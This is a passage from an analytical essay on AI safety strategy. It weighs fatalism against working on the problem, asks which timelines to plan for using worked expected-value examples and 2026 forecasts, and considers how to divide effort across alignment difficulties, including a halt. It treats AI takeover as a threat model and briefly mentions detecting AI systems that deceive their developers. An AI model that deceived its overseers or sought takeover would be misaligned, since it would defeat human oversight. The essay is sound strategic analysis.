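Ladish answered that when nobody knows of an out, playing to your outs mostly means searching for one, for example by looking for new alignment strategies, recruiting very talented researchers or finding policies that would slow the race. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Ladish concedes much of the objection. One critic replied that if the advice amounts to learning more about the game, the slogan about outs adds nothing.

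The most serious worry was that the slogan could encourage reckless or violent acts. Ladish had said that such plans are mostly stupid and unlikely to work. A reader replied that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people misunderstanding the slogan could be enough. If a slogan leads 99 people to raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points each, and one person to lower it by 2 points, it does more harm than good. Ladish thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example isn't very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

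Yudkowsky's post contains a better answer. He observed that some people who hear "maximise expected value" count only the consequence they have in mind. They conclude that they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor, forgetting the lost trust, the likely arrest and the damage to their cause's reputation. He also pointed out that a low chance of success is a reason against breaking moral rules, because the harm is nearly certain and the benefit is unlikely. Someone who says "we're doomed anyway, so anything is worth trying" has this backwards, unless the act really has no downside.

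### Plans built on convenient assumptions

In the 2017 dialogue, Amber responds to bad news by suggesting that she assume Coral is wrong because, she reasons, she can win only if that is true. Coral can just about imagine somebody doing this once in a lifetime, but Amber admits that she does it whenever winning starts to look unlikely.

This resembles the sound rule that people should base their choices on the worlds they can affect. But people can follow that rule by weighting those worlds when they decide, without believing they live in one, and the difference grows quickly as assumptions accumulate. Suppose a researcher assumes that dangerous AI is ten years away, that the leading companies will share their safety results, that a certain training method will keep working, that governments will act on early warnings and that the first failures will be mild. If each assumption has a 50%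 chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3%, so a plan that needs all of them has about a 97% chance of being useless.

The error can change which plan looks best. Suppose one plan would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but only in a kind of world that is 5% likely, so it adds 1 point overall. Another plan adds 2 points in every world, so it is twice as good. A person who has stopped thinking about the other 95% compares 20 points with 2 and picks the wrong plan. If her plan also lowers the chance of survival by half a point in those other worlds, it adds only about 0.5 points overall.

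Relying on an unlikely assumption can be reasonable. The first plan would be the better one if the worlds it assumes were more than 10% likely and it did no harm elsewhere. Ladish also distinguished assumptions that are merely comfortable from conditions that must be met for humanity to survive. For example, if survival requires both a method of alignment and an agreement to use it, a researcher can reasonably work on the method even if she doubts that the agreement will come, although her work is worth less in expectation because both are needed. The method would be useful in nearly all the worlds where humanity survives, whereas a comfortable assumption may hold in very few of them.

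In 2022, Yudkowsky gave further reasons not to plan as if the world were more convenient than it is. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something unforeseen made the problem easier and people who had kept facing the facts were in a position to use it. That favours general preparation, such as training researchers and building teams that can run large experiments, because it would help with many kinds of good news. He also thought plans in this field succeed much less often than they seem likely to. A plan that looked certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and one that appeared to have a 40% chance would have practically none.

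People should surely discount somewhat for optimism in a new field where they can't fully test their ideas in advance. But Yudkowsky's discount is extreme, and he supported it mainly by analogy with rockets and computer security. If we applied it to every proposal, it would also rule out political ones, yet Yudkowsky has since put his effort into politics.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares have urged since 2025

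In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably have a higher priority than research. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, and the two men want governments to make sure that nobody builds it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, lists among its main points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

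They repeated the call a year later. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argued for heeding the warning signs and acting immediately. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting", gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and asked for "all hands on deck".

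People who cite Yudkowsky as a reason to give up have misunderstood him. He thinks that aligning a superintelligence with anything like present methods has almost no chance of working, but that stopping its construction has a better chance. It makes sense to move effort from work that would barely change the odds of success to work that may change them more. Whether pursuing a ban would do so is a separate question, and the obstacles to an agreement are large.

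### Whether fatalism reduces effort

The argument over slogans in 2022 relied on anecdotes. Ladish knew a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But one reader of "Death With Dignity" said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they realised they couldn't leave the problem to the experts.

The evidence about climate change is better. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two sets of surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it. Those who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay, and the belief also seemed to weaken the effect of seeing the danger.

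This supports the distinction between pessimism and fatalism, since belief in danger and belief in futility went with opposite behaviour. But surveys like these can't show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. Some people may do nothing because they think climate change is unstoppable, while others may say it is unstoppable to excuse doing nothing. The surveys also relied on self-reports, and cutting one's own emissions is different from choosing a career in AI safety or campaigning for a law.

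No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether fatalism about AI reduces effort. The closest is a small survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). It compared the answers of 89 people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Soares gave a talk based on the book and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him about it. The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

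In this audience, greater pessimism went with more support for action. Respondents estimated the risk on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone could answer 90% and still believe that a law would prevent the disaster. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many were fatalists. It also measured opinions immediately after the event, not later actions, and the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares note that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous.

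A better study would ask people separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much that depends on what people do, and then check whether they gave money, wrote to a legislator or changed jobs. Until somebody runs one, the climate surveys are the best guide. Mayer and Smith advise communicators to present climate change as difficult but solvable. Presenting AI risk that way is honest only if the communicator believes it is true. Yudkowsky warned against exaggerating hope to keep people calm or win their support, because nobody could then trust what they heard when real hope appeared. But communicators who believe that people can still affect the outcome could say so without lowering their estimate of the danger.

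### When stopping is reasonable

A person who rejects fatalism may still have good reason to stop. If her work raises the probability of survival by Δ*p*, survival is worth *V* more than catastrophe, and the work costs her *C*, she should stop when

Δ*p* × *V* < *C*.

*C* includes the value of whatever else she could have done with her time. In the earlier example, *V* was 100 and *C* was 1, so her work had to add at least one percentage point to the chance of success. If she could double the odds from a starting chance of 1%, she would add 0.98 of a point, which is just too little, so she should stop. From a starting chance of 2%, she would add 1.9 points and should carry on.

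As with voting, the answer also depends on whose lives she counts. If she cares equally about all eight billion people alive, a career that raises the probability of survival by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If she could instead save 100 lives by earning money and donating it to a malaria charity, she should switch only if she thinks her work on AI raises that probability by less than about one in 80 million.

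Some people distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast benefit. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can promise a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over your wallet positive. Philosophers disagree about how to respond. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if 100,000 people could each raise the chance of survival by one in a million, together they would add ten percentage points, and they would lose that whole gain if each of them ignored such a small chance. Other responses are to accept the calculation or to limit how valuable any outcome can be.

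Most people who work on AI safety don't have to settle this dispute. One researcher's effect may be tiny because she is one of many people working on a fairly likely danger, as one voter's effect is tiny in a large election. The mugger's promise is different because it is almost certainly false, and no number of helpers would make it likely. The dispute does matter to someone who thinks humanity as a whole has only a one-in-a-billion chance of survival. In the discussion of "Death With Dignity", one person thought even that chance would be worth working for, but a MIRI employee called the figure far too low and said they would be shocked if Yudkowsky believed it.

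Failure can also be a reason to stop, because it is evidence about the problem. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers imagined an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that a bridge meeting certain requirements is possible, and who would lower that estimate to less than 10% after working on it for a while without success. Suppose a year of work has a 70% chance of finding the design if one exists. The first year then has a 17.5% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the bridge is possible drops to 9%, and a second year has a 6% chance of success. If the prize is worth ten times the cost of a year's work, the engineer should try for one year and stop if that fails.

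Alignment is harder to judge, because a failed attempt may show only that the approach was bad. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them without knowing how hard the problem is. Such a person may be right to abandon one approach and try another. Failing with several quite different approaches is a better reason to give up than failing many times with the same one.

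Stopping doesn't have to be permanent either. Yudkowsky defended his decision to ease off by saying that nobody can work at full strength all the time, and that effort matters more at some times than at others. A tired researcher might do more good by resting now and returning when new evidence or a political opening allows the same effort to improve humanity's odds more, as long as the decisive period hasn't already passed.

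## Whether to plan for short or long timelines

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some decisive level, such as fully automated AI research. They affect which plans are worth starting, because some plans produce results within months and others take a decade. If that level is only two years away, an engineer at an AI company can still be useful next month, but a teenager who hopes to become a senator won't be in office in time.

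Choosing which timeline to plan for means weighing both how likely each one is and how much leverage it offers. Leverage is how much improvement to expect from a given effort if that timeline is the real one. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can do more about.

Both matter, because the expected benefit of some work is

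P(short) × L(short) + P(long) × L(long),

where P is the probability of each timeline and L is the leverage in it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach the decisive level soon, and that her work would achieve three times as much if it did. The short timeline then contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the long one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should give the short timeline 43% of the weight when she chooses a plan, though she should still believe it is only 20% likely, as with the worlds she can affect.

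### A master's degree and the DIAL distribution

*Timelines to what?* (2026), a post by tlevin for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies this reasoning to a career decision. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. It would make her 40% more effective in every later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her experience would matter more. If she expects AI to transform the world at the end of 2033, the two plans are equal, because she can work seven years without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which also comes to seven.

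When tlevin uses a range of possible dates instead of a single one, however, the degree is only slightly the better choice. The post also argues that when people make the decisions that shape the outcome matters more than when some capability arrives. Some of these decisions have probably happened already, and others will come after AI can do its own research, when people decide how to use it. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but put 40% of what tlevin calls "decision importance" after 2036.

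The table multiplies Greenblatt's estimates by tlevin's guesses about leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The post calls the last column the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
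| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

We can ignore the last row, since she will be equally effective after 2036 whether or not she takes the degree. Using decision importance alone, starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, which slightly favors the degree. Using the adjusted shares, starting now scores 87 and the degree about 61. She should skip the degree, because it would keep her away during the two years when her work could do the most good.

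The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey. tlevin says they are quite possibly "totally wrong", though the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. But the advice to start now doesn't need a multiplier as large as 3. It holds as long as leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is in the next two periods. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to match starting now.

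The estimates of decision importance are also rough, since they come from one person in one conversation. They can easily count neglect twice. If someone rates early decisions as important partly because few people are trying to influence them, that neglect is already in the second column and shouldn't also raise the multiplier.

Even so, tlevin doesn't rule out taking a master's degree, and doubts that people in AI safety are dividing their effort very differently from what these numbers imply. A degree will at least be useful in many situations if the years before 2029 turn out not to be decisive. Research aimed at the 2040s is riskier, because researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then.

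### What survival is worth on each timeline

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note that questions the preference for planning around short timelines. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Let *S* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. Forethought measures *V* on a scale from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the best future we could achieve. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *V*, and people can improve it in two ways:

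reducing takeover risk is worth (increase in *S*) × *V*

improving the future is worth (increase in *V*) × *S*.

People who argue about timelines usually consider only how much they can increase *S*. But preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator is likely to seize power soon afterwards. Working to improve the human future also achieves less if there probably won't be one.

The note's two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated *V* for the three scenarios.

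| Estimate of *V* | Full automation by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four chances: that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that they don't then go wrong in working out what they want or in bargaining with others. For 2035, Mia multiplied 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%. (Her four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 still comes out well ahead.)

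The middle date does best because one danger falls as the date gets later and the other rises. Mia thinks that if the United States gains a decisive advantage over other countries, the risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 scenario, when AI would improve very suddenly, and 7% in the 2045 scenario. But she thinks the chance that China gains such an advantage rises from 10% to 50%, and that extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of those cases. Her low estimate for 2045 therefore depends heavily on a guess about Chinese politics two decades from now.

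By Mia's figures, survival in the 2035 scenario is worth 1.29 times as much as survival in the 2027 scenario. By Will's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Suppose a researcher thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and could reduce the risk of takeover in the 2035 scenario by one percentage point. She should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk in that scenario by at least 1.29 points, or 1.54 if she agrees with Will.

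Will's figures are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power. This hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios, but it does affect which kind of work to do. Cutting the risk of takeover in 2035 by a given amount is worth about four times as much to Mia as to Will. If they agree about *S* and about how far people can raise *V*, Will has much more reason than Mia to prefer improving the future to cutting that risk.

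Forethought's advice differs by role. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plausibly focus on short timelines, because there would be too little time to train anyone else. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build organisations and might also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers that humans still control. For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates like 2045, because *S* is probably higher on longer timelines and it is unclear whether *V* becomes easier or harder to raise.

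Mia and Will don't put much trust in their numbers. They first expected longer timelines to have better futures, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's chances would grow. They say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. That seems right, since Mia's gap between 2027 and 2035 would close if she raised one of her four figures for 2027 from 50% to 65%. They consider the formula more important than the estimates, and it is certainly more reliable.

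### Neglect, growth and the odds of success

The main argument that effort has more leverage if timelines are short is that the problem would be more neglected. If the decisive period is ten years away, governments and large charities will have had time to notice the danger, so one more person will add less. Work aimed at short timelines can also be better targeted, because we know which companies are likely to build the most powerful systems in the next two years, roughly how they will build them, and which politicians will be in office. Someone planning for 2045 has to guess all of this.

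A longer wait lets people build up resources. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years between the first two scenarios, growth of 10% would double its resources and growth of 25% would multiply them by six. With eight more years of science and philosophy, people might also find better ways to use those resources. Some of the threats, such as coups carried out with AI, have been analysed in depth only in the last few years.

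A field becomes less neglected as it grows. If it becomes six times as large, it can achieve more in total, but the next person to join probably achieves less. Expected growth is therefore a good reason to recruit, teach or save money now, because the benefits of that work can grow with the field, but it gives a researcher little reason to postpone her own experiments until 2035, when more people will be around to do them.

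A person's P(doom) can also favour planning for either short or long timelines. Greenblatt thinks that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. On the logistic success curve, this is true for someone who is fairly optimistic. If she gives humanity a 50% chance on a short timeline and 90% on a long one, a small improvement in the log odds adds nearly three times as many percentage points on the short one. But if she puts those chances at 2% and 30%, the same improvement adds about ten times as many on the long one. "Play to your outs" can then be an argument for planning on more time. Even with those lower chances, if she is more than about 91% sure that the timeline is short, most of the expected gain still comes from the short timeline.

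Another argument for dealing with short timelines first is that people can postpone work for the 2030s but not work for 2027. This holds for tasks that take the same effort whenever people do them, such as writing advice for a government that doesn't exist yet. It fails for projects that take a long time to develop, such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China.

### Broad timelines and the replies

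In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probabilities widely instead of choosing between short and long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree and many are very uncertain themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at almost everything. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

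He concludes that a community should prepare for several quite different worlds. By 2035 the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want. People should therefore be less inclined to tailor their plans to today's companies and politicians, or to say things that will discredit themselves if nothing dramatic happens soon.

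Ord also thinks that people who work on AI underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives only a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so a book keeps 80% of its value.

That calculation leaves out leverage, though Ord acknowledges elsewhere that neglect can matter more than the risk of being too late. If work achieves three times as much in the 20% of cases where AI arrives early, a project with immediate results has an expected value of 1.4, compared with 0.8 for an equally good book. The book would then have to be 1.75 times as good as the alternative, instead of 1.25 times. Many books would not be that much better, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the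 next one.

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that timelines should be broad but thought most people should focus on short ones. One of his reasons was that work for short timelines is usually still useful on longer ones, while work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives early. Suppose a project aimed at short timelines keeps 70% of its value on a long one, but a project aimed at long timelines keeps only 20% of its value on a short one. If the projects are equally good on the timelines they are meant for, the first is better whenever the short timeline has more than 27% of the leverage-adjusted weight. If both projects kept the same share of their value, the threshold would be 50%.

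Whether work transfers this well depends on the kind of work. A method for catching an AI system that is deceiving its developers could be useful for many years. But one reader objected that AI companies use short timelines to justify racing to the front, hoping to make AI safe once they are there, and that this racing does harm if there is more time than they assumed.

Ord and another reader disagreed about how much people are already preparing for AI to arrive soon. Ord thought governments and universities should prepare more for early arrival, but that AI safety specialists might already be focusing on it too much. The reader answered that reports on problems other than alignment almost never discuss how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived soon. Both could be right, because many people may be working on alignment for short timelines while hardly anyone is preparing for the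 other problems that early AI would bring.

### Faster progress in late 2026

Forecasts moved a lot during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given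 it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

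The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

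OpenAI's data suggest the same. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of human research at once and used the computing power it had accumulated. If so, the sudden drop is a catch-up that won't continue at the same rate.

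AI also remains weaker at judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so this weakness is a reason to expect full automation to take longer than the extrapolations suggest.

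Together, these findings justify a large shift towards short timelines but not certainty about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Ord told Robert Wiblin in August, before the METR report, that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Suppose someone responds to the new evidence by moving a quarter of all decision importance to earlier dates, so that the four periods in the table have 40%, 25%, 15% and 20%. With the same multipliers, the years before 2029 get 72% of the weight instead of 44%. The master's degree now loses 56 to 80 even without the multipliers.

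The news has a less obvious effect on leverage. Short timelines are less neglected now that the heads of leading companies talk publicly about slowing down, but some kinds of work have become more promising. Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to help set common limits on progress. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Someone who knows how to measure AI progress, or check that a company is keeping to a limit, has an opportunity that didn't exist in January.

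The end of 2027 was nearly two years away when Forethought published its note and is now about one year away, so a project that needs 18 months would now finish too late to affect the outcome in that scenario. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety have plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that they try to persuade AI companies or the state of California to slow or pause development, or prepare to lobby the federal government in case an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack occurs. For outside technical experts, he suggests measuring how far AI research is already automated and investigating incidents, so that a pause would be based on evidence.

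So a single multiplier for everybody is misleading. A person who already advises a company or a governor may have more than three times as much leverage before 2029 as she would later. A newcomer has almost no leverage before 2029, so the first period can be left out of her calculation. If her leverage is equal in the next two periods, the degree comes out ahead by 56 to 40, even with the earlier dates.

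The calculations so far also assume that nobody's work affects when full automation comes, but a successful campaign for a slowdown would delay it. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% with full automation in 2027 and 70% with full automation in 2035, then on Mia's values for the future, the expected value of the future is 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 for 2027 and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189 for 2035. If automation would otherwise come in 2027, raising the chance of a delay to 2035 by one percentage point would be worth as much as cutting the risk of takeover in the 2027 scenario by 0.4 percentage points.

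But a world that reaches 2035 because of a pause would differ from one where AI was hard to build. Forethought expects AI to improve less suddenly on longer timelines, partly because each improvement would be harder to make. A pause wouldn't make improvements harder, and if companies kept buying chips during it, progress could be very fast afterward. The benefit of a pause would depend on what people did with the extra years.

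Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. The first requirement is too strict to apply to every individual's plan, since the newcomer's best option can be a degree that would be useless in 2027. It makes more sense for the field as a whole, which needs some people who are ready now. The second requirement applies to individuals too. If a campaigner tells legislators that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, they may stop listening to her in 2028 if it hasn't. If she says that it could arrive then, she can still ask for urgent action and keep her credibility if it doesn't.

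## Dividing effort between easy, middling and hard alignment

Someone who has decided which years to plan for still has to decide how hard an alignment problem to plan for. If alignment is easy, AI companies will manage it without special help. If it is close to impossible, research will achieve little, and it may be better to try to stop AI development. Research is most useful if the difficulty is in between.

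### From guaranteed to intractable

Opinions about the difficulty form a spectrum, and five points along it lead to different policies.

| Alignment is | Because | So society needs |
|---|---|---|
| guaranteed | great intelligence brings good goals with it | no special work on alignment |
| safe through markets | dangerous products would cost companies money | light rules, mainly on transparency |
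| safe through ordinary care | normal caution by employees and regulators adds to market pressure | moderate rules and protection for whistleblowers |
| tractable | ordinary care would fail, but a feasible extra effort would succeed | much more research, stricter rules and legal liability |
| intractable | no feasible research effort would succeed in time | a halt to development, or severe limits on it |

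People who hold any of the first three views can say that alignment will happen "by default", but they would mean different things. The view that alignment is guaranteed is the most extreme, since it implies that nobody could build a superintelligent system with bad goals. Even if superintelligent systems always discovered what is objectively good, that might not protect us, because they might conclude that the universe would be better if beings that feel more pleasure took our place.

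The view that ordinary care is enough is easier to believe, but it doesn't mean safety researchers could stop working, because ordinary care includes the work they already do. The line between ordinary care and extra effort is also partly a matter of definition, so two people who expect the same future could describe it differently.

The argument for concentrating on tractable alignment is that this is the most affectable scenario, the one in which human choices have the largest effect on the outcome. If markets or ordinary care would be enough to align AI, extra effort adds little. If alignment is intractable, only limits on development could help, and governments would struggle to agree on and enforce them. If alignment is tractable, extra effort is necessary and likely to work. Someone who thinks this scenario is less than 50% likely may therefore still have good reason to plan for it.

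Part of this is true by definition, because a tractable problem is one that feasible effort can solve. But comparing the tractable world with the intractable one means comparing the best thing people could do in each, and if alignment is intractable, the best thing is to stop development. So the argument depends on a halt being much harder to achieve than successful research, and people who favour a halt dispute that.

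### The case for a halt

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will keep improving past human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. They note that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI passes through the human range as quickly in research and strategy, researchers will have little time to study almost dangerous systems before they face dangerous ones. And if an alignment method fails on a superintelligent system, nobody may be left to correct it.

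A halt also has an advantage over alignment research because it doesn't require anyone to know how hard alignment is. It prevents the catastrophe if alignment is hard, gives researchers more time if the difficulty is middling, and only delays the benefits of AI if alignment is easy.

Supporters of an international halt can also argue that it is feasible. Developers still need enormous data centres to train a leading model, much of the public is already worried, and the heads of several leading companies have called for a slowdown. Few people have ever worked full-time on a halt, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it can't be achieved. As in the game of pacing and racing, telling governments that a halt is impossible makes it less likely.

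The invented figures below show how this could work out. "Easy" covers the first three views in the table above, "middle" is tractable alignment and "hard" is intractable alignment.

| World | Probability | Survival without a halt | Survival with a lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 98% | 98% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 60% | 90% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 5% | 85% |

On average, a halt adds 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 36 percentage points to the chance of survival. A third of that comes from the middle world, so a person can want a halt without believing that alignment is intractable. Delay also does harm, since people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. If that harm is as bad as losing 6 points of survival in every world, the net benefit of a halt is 30 points.

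Suppose a sum spent on alignment research would add one percentage point in the middle world and nothing in the others, or 0.4 points on average. The same sum spent on a campaign would do more good if it raised the chance of a halt by more than 0.4 / 0.30, or about 1.3 percentage points. People who understand neural networks have no special knowledge of whether a campaign would do that, so the claim that effort matters most in the middle world is partly a judgement about politics.

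The main reason for doubt is how long a halt would have to last. It would have to hold until researchers solve alignment or, if alignment is impossible, indefinitely, while chips improve and training gets cheaper. If a realistic halt would eventually collapse, and so raised survival in the hard world only to 25%, the net benefit would drop from 30 points to 12, and the campaign would have to raise the chance of a halt by 3.3 points to match the research. An agreement also depends on the leaders and circumstances of the time. A war between the United States and China would probably rule one out, and an elderly president who hopes that AI will extend his life has a personal reason to hurry.

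### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, divided the possibilities in a similar way. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as training on human ratings were already largely sufficient, and the main dangers were misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, people could not control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

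Anthropic planned different work for each case. In an optimistic scenario, its safety research would matter less, and it could speed up useful applications of AI and help governments deal with the social effects. In an intermediate scenario, it would identify the dangers and find safer ways to train powerful models. In a pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and warn the world, so that dangerous AI could be stopped from being built. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful, so people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had good evidence otherwise.

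This was a reasonable plan for a company that did not know how hard alignment was. But Anthropic had to build powerful models in order to study them, and in a pessimistic scenario that would bring the danger closer.

Since then, the company has dropped its promise to stop alone, and Amodei opposes a general pause. But the company has become more willing to ask the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 it mentioned halting AI progress only as a response to scenarios near the pessimistic end.

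Amodei says Anthropic's strategy has not changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed actions that seemed to conflict with the company's warnings, including $500 billion of deals for computing power. Amodei answered that Anthropic has long pursued a "race to the top", raising standards across the industry by showing that developers can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he listed choices that had lost the company money or influence, such as supporting a California AI law and delaying its Mythos model.

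Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the alignment problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder. That seems right. Anthropic's strategy is a bet that the problems are of this middling difficulty. Amodei's list of sacrifices shows that the company takes the bet seriously, but doesn't show that the bet is correct.

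### An example of dividing effort

Suppose the three worlds have the same probabilities as before, and each piece of work is useful only in the world it is aimed at. Suppose also that, each in its own world, work aimed at the middle world is 10 times as effective as work aimed at the easy world, and work aimed at the hard world is 3 times as effective as work aimed at the easy world.

| World | Probability | Effectiveness | Product | Share with constant returns | Share with logarithmic returns |
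|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 6% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 | 100% | 77% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 17% |

If returns are constant, meaning each extra unit of effort achieves as much as the one before, a unit aimed at the middle world is always worth 4.0 and a unit aimed at the hard world 0.9, so all the effort should go to the middle world. This would change only if work on the hard world were more than 13 times as effective as work on the easy world, instead of 3 times.

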